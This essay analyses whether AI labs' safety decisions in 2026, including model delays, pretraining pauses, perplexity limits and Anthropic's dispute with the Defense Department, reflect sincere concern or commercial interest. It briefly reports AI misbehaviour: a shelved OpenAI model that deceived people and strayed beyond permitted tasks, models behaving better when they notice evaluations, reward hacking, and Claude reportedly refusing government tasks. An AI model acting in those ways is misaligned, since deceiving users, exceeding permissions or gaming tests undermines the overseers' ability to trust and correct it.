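Anthropic held back Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, from February to June 2026. The model's hacking abilities had alarmed many people, and in April the company called it too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a sceptical programmer's blog.

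The safety argument for delay is that criminals could use such a model to find flaws in software and attack before anyone had fixed them. Each month of delay gives the software's owners more time to fix the flaws, which helps only if they learn about them and act.

A shortage of computing power could also explain the delay. Anthropic began renting computing power from SpaceX in May, a month before the restriction ended, and spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. If its chips were already in full use, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though it withheld its best model for much of that time, so the sales it gave up may have been smaller than Amodei's remark suggests. But a company that was only short of chips would normally charge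 a very high price rather than turn away customers willing to pay it.

Some people suspect that Anthropic held the model back for publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. This might explain the April announcement, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had already held the model for two months without announcing it. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, which was embarrassing for Anthropic because it had just explained why it was keeping people out.

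The delay also had a less obvious commercial benefit, because competitors can't distil a model they can't access. Meanwhile, Anthropic could use Mythos to help build its successors. The company may have lost much of its lead in commercial products but kept most of its lead in research.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of Anthropic's decisions, including the one to hold back Mythos, were expensive. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations left the company little choice in some of them, though he doesn't say that Mythos was one. Anthropic most likely held the model back because it feared cyberattacks, and the shortage of chips made doing so cheaper. Records of how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had that spring would help to show how much cheaper.

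### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

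Those faults are dangerous, and they also make a bad product. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to lie about its work or stray into other systems. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 even if it cared only about its customers and reputation. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 in November, so its customers waited only a month or two longer for an upgrade.

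OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost" but doesn't say how large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to related work on securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

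This work followed the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had strong business reasons to do it. Another such attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsh regulation. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that it would make the same sacrifice for a danger that threatened only other people.

### Six weeks in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

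As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. Neither step depends on what rivals do. In that respect Anthropic went further than in September, when it committed itself only to the evaluators.

According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its October 26 prospectus that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its files against theft. The company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. The blog treats this as the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, which is consistent with the dates.

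Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact as a risk before the share sale and as leadership afterwards. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a costly precaution is a risk to shareholders. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable because, as the blog concedes, a company can get into legal trouble for lying in a prospectus. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

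The blog also objects that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, filed its public prospectus on October 26, released two more models on November 9 and listed its shares on November 19. But 66 of the 80 days from the first essay to the second fell within ten days of at least one of those four events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had a more than 80% chance of looking suspiciously timed.

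Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American labs are so close together. A six-week stop to all of Anthropic's work would equal more than a third of a four-month lead, but the company delayed only one stage. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

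The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. By January its researchers may have found better methods, so the new model could partly make up for its late start. If that happens, the delay will shorten Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, and the public will gain little time. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its models harder to steal, a benefit that an estimate of arrival dates doesn't include.

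The 14-day wait could matter more, because it slows the use of AI to improve AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

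Amodei wants a law that would make frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days. The same forecasters estimate that this wait would delay automated AI research by about two months and automated white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They consider the delay helpful but far too short, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

A wait imposed by law would not necessarily help the leaders. Amodei would apply it to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a trailing company using a weaker model might not have to wait and could catch up. Tech Trenches raises the opposite concern, that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford the wait and the testing better than a lab still trying to reach the frontier. Which effect is larger would depend on where the government set the threshold. For now, Anthropic alone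 decides which of its research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites an estimate that this added about $190 billion to the company's value. If investors were rewarding Anthropic for the delay, this safety commitment was very profitable.

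One better explanation is that MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, added Anthropic to some of them at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy an index must buy shares of the companies in it, which tends to push up the price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

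But joining an index doesn't guarantee that a company's share price will rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Traders also knew about the MSCI change in advance and could have bought earlier.

Other AI shares rose on the same day. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports gains of more than 7% for Alphabet (Google's owner), almost 9% for CoreWeave (which rents out computing power) and 1.4% for the chip maker Nvidia. Subtracting a similar company's gain gives a rough estimate of the effect of the news about Anthropic. This leaves about 7 percentage points using CoreWeave and 14.5 using Nvidia. But neither company is very similar to Anthropic, and the remainder also includes the effects of speculation about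 strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement on encryption.

Even a perfect calculation would reveal little about the delay itself, because investors had had five weeks to react to Anthropic's disclosure of it. The length of the delay, the 14-day wait and the proposals for new laws were more likely to be new to them. The shares were also extremely volatile, and had fallen to $73.85 the previous Wednesday, below the $83 at which Anthropic had sold them. The rise shows at most that the announcement didn't frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else affecting the shares that day.

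### Choosing what to limit

A company can also gain from the way an agreement measures progress. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, averaged over a large number of tokens (*N*) that the model hasn't seen before:

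log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

Lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts GPT-4 at about 0.91, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or a probability of about 47%, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wants labs to agree not to cross certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

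Unlike a pause, a ceiling like this shrinks the leader's lead, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop while followers can keep improving until they reach it too. If a ceiling holds the leader back for four months, a follower four months behind catches up completely. OpenAI would therefore hurt itself by proposing one if its only advantage were a lead on perplexity.

But perplexity measures only pretraining. Labs also improve models afterwards, especially by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would have left it free to keep improving its models. Its pretraining has improved quickly since then,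 so a limit would now restrict it more.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own scores. He compared OpenAI's models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
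| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that labs could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards in that training are flawed, a model can learn to get high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

Anthropic had its own reasons to dislike the proposed perplexity limit, which would restrict pretraining just as the company was about to pretrain a new frontier model in January. Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including capability tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic had already committed to the evaluators and a short waiting period, so a rule requiring them would add little to its existing commitments.

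Kaplan's main objection doesn't depend on his motives, since Mowshowitz raised it too and Pachocki had acknowledged that a model can become more capable without its perplexity falling. The objection is strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. With a good capability test added, the limit would have covered o3.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. These models therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. The lower threshold that Anthropic proposed in June would probably bring more of its own models under the rules.

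## Safety as a selling point

A lab can also make money from safety without hindering anyone. If businesses want an AI agent that doesn't leak or delete their files, a lab that sells one can charge more for it, just as a carmaker can charge more for better brakes.

Staff may value safety too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2021 mainly because they felt its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. A researcher who will accept lower pay to work at a careful lab saves that lab money. Investors may also accept a lower return from a company that is less likely to ruin itself.

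Safety precautions can also reduce what a company loses to lawsuits. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment from 5% to 2%, it saves $60 million a year on average. But a company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster many times larger than one that would bankrupt it.

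A lab also gains when its rivals are careful. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to want common safety rules, even if they don't raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

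### Competing on quality

Suppose two labs sell equally good models to 100 customers, each of whom will buy one. Each model costs 10 per customer to supply. The labs undercut each other until the price is 10 and neither makes a profit.

Now one lab spends an extra 6 per customer on safety. The amount customers would pay for that extra safety is spread evenly from 0 to 30. The safer lab's best price is 34 and its rival's is 22. The safer model therefore costs 12 more, and the 60 customers who value the extra safety at more than that buy it. The safer lab earns 18 on each of them, or 1,080 in total, while its rival earns 12 on each of the other 40, or 480.

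Both labs gain because they no longer sell the same thing. More generally, if *d* is the most that any customer would pay for the extra safety and *e* is its cost per customer, their profits are:

Safer lab: 100 × (2*d* − *e*)² / 9*d*

Other lab: 100 × (*d* + *e*)² / 9*d*

All but the 20 customers who care most about safety are worse off than when both models cost 10, because they pay more than the improvement is worth to them. A safety commitment can therefore enrich a lab and help its rival while leaving most buyers worse off.

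If a law then sets a minimum standard that the safer lab already meets, the effect depends on whether customers care about what the law requires.

| What the law makes the other lab do | Safer lab earns | Other lab earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,080 | 480 |
| Spend 3 per customer on safety that customers value at up to 15 | 540 | 240 |
| Spend 3 per customer on safety that customers ignore | 1,203 | 403 |

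If the law makes the other lab's model visibly safer, the two products become more alike, the labs compete harder on price, and the safer lab loses half its profit. The safer lab gains if the law instead makes the other lab spend money on something customers ignore. For small changes in this example, the safer lab gains only if the other lab's cost rises by more than about 1.1 times the most any customer would pay for the improvement.

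Rules against catastrophic misuse probably belong in the bottom row of the table because they mostly protect people other than the customer. A firm that buys Claude to write software isn't paying to stop someone else from making a bioweapon. A lab that already takes such precautions can gain from a law that requires them, but a lab gives up money if it backs a law that helps rivals match its most popular safety features.

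### What customers can see

Safety can help sell a model only if customers can tell which model is safer, either before they buy it or soon afterwards. They can judge everyday reliability, because a programmer will quickly notice an agent that deletes files. The risk of rare disasters is harder to judge from experience. If one model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a customer who used both for a year would have about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster from either.

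When customers can't tell which labs are safe, a lab can claim to be safe without spending anything on safety. The honest lab in the example still pays 6 more per customer but can't charge more, so it loses money or drops the precaution. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market. Buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay the full price for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

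Even the company selling an AI model may not know how safe it is. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its models might be aware of its evaluations, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Outside evaluators could make a lab's claims more believable, so a lab that really is safer has a commercial reason to let them in. But if a model behaves better when it notices a test, outside evaluators could overestimate its safety too.

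### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that competition will make other labs more careful. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a lab could be careful and still succeed commercially.

Amodei said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that many recruits came to Anthropic because of its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. He said he asked them to tell the labs they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that other labs soon had interpretability teams too. He added that this took away Anthropic's advantage, so the company had to find something new.

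The pricing example supports that last remark, because the leader's profit falls from 1,080 to 540 when the other lab closes half the safety gap. A lab that cared only about money would want credit for starting a race to the top but would prefer that other labs not improve their safety.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic caused other labs to change. Several published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that pressure from regulators could explain the similarity just as well. Stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence would be labs changing most in the areas where they had lost recruits. Competition can also weaken safety commitments. According to The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model requires caution, then moved them as competitive pressure grew.

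The more serious objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race to build more capable AI. It has long believed that leading on safety requires building advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Each good model it releases gives rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic also responds to its rivals' models. Opus 5.5 was meant to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters report cited in Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026).

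Anthropic said that release was consistent with Amodei's recent call for a slowdown because he was mainly worried about future models that could fully automate AI research. The two are compatible, but sales of today's models help pay for those future ones. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

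Some of Anthropic's former allies now consider it a threat. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

How much Anthropic speeds up the race depends on what the other labs would have done without it. OpenAI was already building large models when Anthropic's founders left, so Anthropic didn't start the race. But a company that sometimes takes the lead puts far more pressure on its rivals than one that is far behind. The objection that Anthropic speeds up the race has therefore grown stronger as the company has become more successful, and the race to the top requires that success.

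### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to remove two limits on how the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude. The court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* gives the details.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

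Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for either use. In surveillance, for example, it might collect far more information than anyone intended and break privacy laws. Anthropic's terms for government customers had ruled out both uses since March 2025, and the department had apparently not objected. The department held that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions.

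On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the limits. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had never applied that label to an American company. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

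Amodei replied on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Spread over two years, it came to $100 million a year, and by the second quarter the company was taking in that much every day. Hegseth's order was far more dangerous because, taken literally, it could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that supply its computing power, which also sell to the military. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

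On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked these measures. She wrote that the government's reasons for the label appeared to be "pretextual" and that its real motive was unlawful retaliation (Breaking Defense, 2026). She reasoned that the department could have stopped using Claude if it was worried about it. She also noted that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic as a partner until the company raised its concerns publicly (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She said it wasn't for the court to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

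In August the California court struck down the label that Lin had blocked. But the government had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a second law, under which a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one. The majority held that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

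The majority also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later fixed those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). But Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

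### A benefit that came afterwards

The ban made Claude popular with the public, and within days its app topped Apple's US chart of free apps. A skeptic could say that Anthropic's principled stand was excellent marketing.

Anthropic probably still lost money. It says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Anthropic is suing the government, so it has reason to estimate high. But it earned only $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, so even doubling that revenue would not have made up for a loss of that size. The new users may be worth more than their subscriptions, because people who like Claude often persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for this reason, according to The New Republic's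 *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

A benefit can explain a decision only if the people deciding expected it. Suppose Anthropic thought that refusing would cost $2 billion and saw a one in four chance of a surge in demand worth $3 billion. It would then have expected to lose $1.25 billion. If the surge came anyway, that would be luck and would not explain why Anthropic refused.

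Hegseth had told Anthropic what the penalty would be, and no comparable case suggested that the public would reward a company for accepting a penalty. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Amodei had told the department that he would respect a decision to switch suppliers and would help with the switch. He was evidently prepared to lose the contract quietly, which would have been unlikely to attract customers.

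Anthropic could foresee that giving in would also hurt it, though. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on these uses in a January essay, and a retreat a month later would have embarrassed him and probably upset staff who had joined because of the company's caution. According to the court order, Anthropic believed that removing the limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity". That identity is also a commercial asset, because the company sells itself as careful. The expected benefit of refusing gives somewhat more reason to doubt the company's motive than the unexpected downloads do, but it seems small beside what Hegseth was threatening.

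Anthropic and its rivals now know that the public may reward an AI company for defying the government, so the motives behind the next refusal will be harder to judge.

### Are warnings of danger advertising?

Some people suspect that AI companies' warnings in general are meant to attract publicity, not just Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. The Business Times quoted the historian Margaret O'Mara, who said AI differs from earlier technologies because the companies building it call it both world-changing and dangerous. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC in September that some of the recent warnings might be public relations and marketing as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their stock market listings, according to Dagens PS.

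The warnings came from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still leads some of its safety research. Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon is unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic, because he accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives and later spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. Hubinger is easier to suspect because he works there, but he was agreeing with Coxon, who had just called Anthropic reckless.

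In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said he wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful AI came closer. His warnings would then grow along with the product even if they were sincere, so this pattern doesn't help distinguish sincerity from commercial motive.

The damage a company risks by frightening people is more informative. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Dagens PS, weeks before Anthropic planned to sell its own shares. Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Someone who only wanted to advertise could have praised the model's abilities without mentioning the risk of extinction.

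Anthropic's prospectus is a poor guide to whether the warnings are sincere, because companies list risks mainly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. They include possible harm to children and to users' mental health, which Anthropic has good legal reason to disclose even though it makes the product look bad.

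Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary ones. He also thinks Anthropic understates how much it would sacrifice for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic used less frightening language when asking investors for money than it uses elsewhere, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts, at least for investors. The theory fits the Mythos announcement better, because the danger there came from an ability that customers might want.

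### Whether buyers pay for safety

Anthropic presents safety to investors as both a strength and an expense. Its prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times to refer to developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic says it can't promise to achieve this purpose. Wang and Soni reported that the company predicts the market will reward trustworthy AI, but describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff.

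I found no direct evidence that buyers pay more for a safer model. According to CNA, the number of Anthropic customers paying $100,000 or more annually grew in one year from under 1,000 to almost 12,000. But much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude for software and office work, and they may simply think it works best.

The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that customers care more about performance than about safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its revenue grew quickly afterward, and growth slowed only when its models compared less well with its rivals'. If many customers had been paying for the promise, some should have left. But they may never have heard of it, or they may have cared more that Anthropic refused the Pentagon that same week.

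A better test would compare what businesses pay for two equally capable models when only one has a good safety record. Even this would mostly measure demand for safety that customers notice, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions. Businesses may pay extra for that without being willing to pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

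## How self-interest shapes sincere belief

Probably the most common case is that people honestly believe what it suits them to believe, which a choice between "sincere" and "cynical" leaves out. An executive might think hard about AI risk and conclude that the world is safer if their own company stays at the frontier. Staying there also makes the executive's shares more valuable. The executive's private messages would match the public speeches, but this would show only that the executive wasn't lying, and self-interest could still have shaped the belief.

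### Two readings of one accident

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes experiments that studied this kind of belief using a lawsuit over a road accident. A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assign two people to play the two sides and give both the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Each knows that the other has the same pages. Each predicts how much a judge who read those pages awarded the motorcyclist (it was $30,560) and says what settlement would be fair. They then have half an hour to agree on a payment, and each loses $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes that pass without an agreement.

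In one experiment, participants played plaintiffs and defendants and predicted how much a judge had awarded. They had nothing to gain from a wrong prediction, because the judge had already decided and the experimenters rewarded accuracy. Even so, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. Economists call this tendency to judge in one's own favor self-serving bias. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were also much less likely to settle.

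In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether selfish predictions prevent settlement, since stubborn people might both predict selfishly and refuse to settle without one causing the other. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case. Others learned them only after they had read it, predicted the award and judged what was fair. The pairs who learned their roles late settled more often. Autor's lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), add that the order no longer seemed to matter once the researchers allowed for differences in the two sides' perceptions. Knowing their side apparently changed how people read the evidence.

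The effect may be smaller than the first results suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller, and one of the statistical analyses favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success and traced the drop in settlements to people weighing the legal arguments in their own favour. People who work at an AI lab are always in the position of the pairs who learned their roles first, because they know which side they are on before they read the next study of AI risk.

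The bias also affects which comparisons people accept as fair. Autor describes a survey in which representatives of teachers' unions and school boards showed this bias when asked which other districts were comparable to their own. The bias could also affect OpenAI if the company ever has to judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" under its competitor clause.

### What reduces the bias

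Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Babcock and colleagues found that disputants who had heard about it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

People can also become biased towards a side without having a financial stake in it. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a class exercise in which 391 law students argued a Supreme Court case or acted as judges. Over half of the students arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those arguing against it. In most of the classes, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Spamann reminded some of them to answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference. Glöckner and Engel (2010), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, found that people who had played a prosecutor or defence lawyer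 stayed biased after leaving the role, even when they could earn a substantial reward for predicting the ruling correctly. An AI lab's policy staff could therefore lean towards the lab's view even if they owned no shares in it.

Professionals can show the bias too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five sets of doubtful accounts. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29% of the accounts, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21%. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. In later experiments, Moore and colleagues offered members of the public money for private valuations that matched those of impartial experts. The private valuations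 still resembled the biased ones they had given publicly, which suggests that they believed them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let labs pay their own evaluators, who could sincerely try to be fair and still be more lenient than if someone else had hired them. Having the government assign evaluators at random would address this problem better, especially if the money came from a common fund.

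Listing the weaknesses in one's own case has worked as a simple remedy in the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues had business students negotiate in pairs, and asked the students in half of the pairs to make such a list first. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs who made lists, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest.

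Listing arguments against one's own position may reduce bias less when people care more about the outcome. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that other researchers tried this with practising lawyers on real cases and it failed. In their own experiment with 468 law students, it reduced bias in predictions of the court's decision but not in judgments of a fair settlement. A lab that asked its staff to write the best case against a new policy might therefore forecast the policy's effects better without getting a fairer view of what the lab owes everyone else.

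People don't always believe what suits them, though. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) repeated a different experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and did not reproduce its main findings. If anything, the beliefs seemed biased in the opposite direction. Most of these experiments also involved students and small stakes, whereas a lab's leaders have months to think and colleagues who can correct them, though those colleagues may share the same bias.

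Sincere bias can also be dangerous. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes a model in which companies that overrate their chances in court spend less on preventing accidents, which makes accidents more likely. An AI lab that sincerely overrated its own safeguards could also spend too little on prevention.

### Why a company's staff agree with it

A company can also end up full of people who believe in its strategy even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers who consider a lab's strategy reckless mostly don't apply for jobs there. Doubters who do join are more likely to leave and less likely to end up in charge.

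Suppose a lab offers jobs to 1,000 qualified researchers, half of whom believe that building frontier models makes the world safer. Of these believers, 80% accept, compared with 20% of the doubters. Each year, 5% of the believers on staff and 25% of the doubters leave. After three years, 89% of the remaining staff believe in the strategy. Repeating the calculation with other starting points shows how little we can infer from this agreement.

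| Believers among all qualified researchers | Believers at the lab after three years |
|---|---|
| 40% | 84% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 60% | 92% |

If much better arguments for the strategy had persuaded 60% of researchers instead of 40%, agreement inside the lab would be only eight percentage points higher. An outsider trying to judge whether the strategy was right would learn more by also surveying the researchers who turned the job down.

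Sorting by belief happened at both companies when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. OpenAI lost people who objected to its approach, and Anthropic began with people who already agreed with one another. Sorting also affects who founds frontier labs, because people who decided in 2021 that nobody should build frontier models did not start companies to build them.

Insiders can reply that they agree because they know more, which may be true. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about this problem, suggests checking whether insiders also make better predictions about related questions. If a lab's staff predict new abilities and accidents better than informed outsiders do, their view of the strategy deserves more weight. Another check is to compare the conclusions of people who heard the arguments before taking the job with those of people who heard them afterward.

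Disagreement inside a lab is more informative than agreement because it persists despite all this sorting. The lab employees' July letter about a slowdown shows that the consensus is far from complete. People who quit in protest have sorted themselves in the opposite direction, and they may exaggerate how many of their former colleagues secretly agree with them.

### Suspicious convergence

Lewis's main argument is about "surprising and suspicious convergence". He gives the example of a man who recommends donating to the opera as the best way to support the arts. When the man learns that his listener mainly wants to improve human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even if the two standards usually agree. For example, tennis players with fast serves tend to be good, but the player with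 the fastest serve isn't the best player.

An AI lab makes a similar claim when it says the policy that is best for the world is also best for the lab. Such a coincidence would be less surprising if the lab had few policies to choose from, or if safety and profit nearly always went together. A claim that the policy was merely good for both would also be much less surprising.

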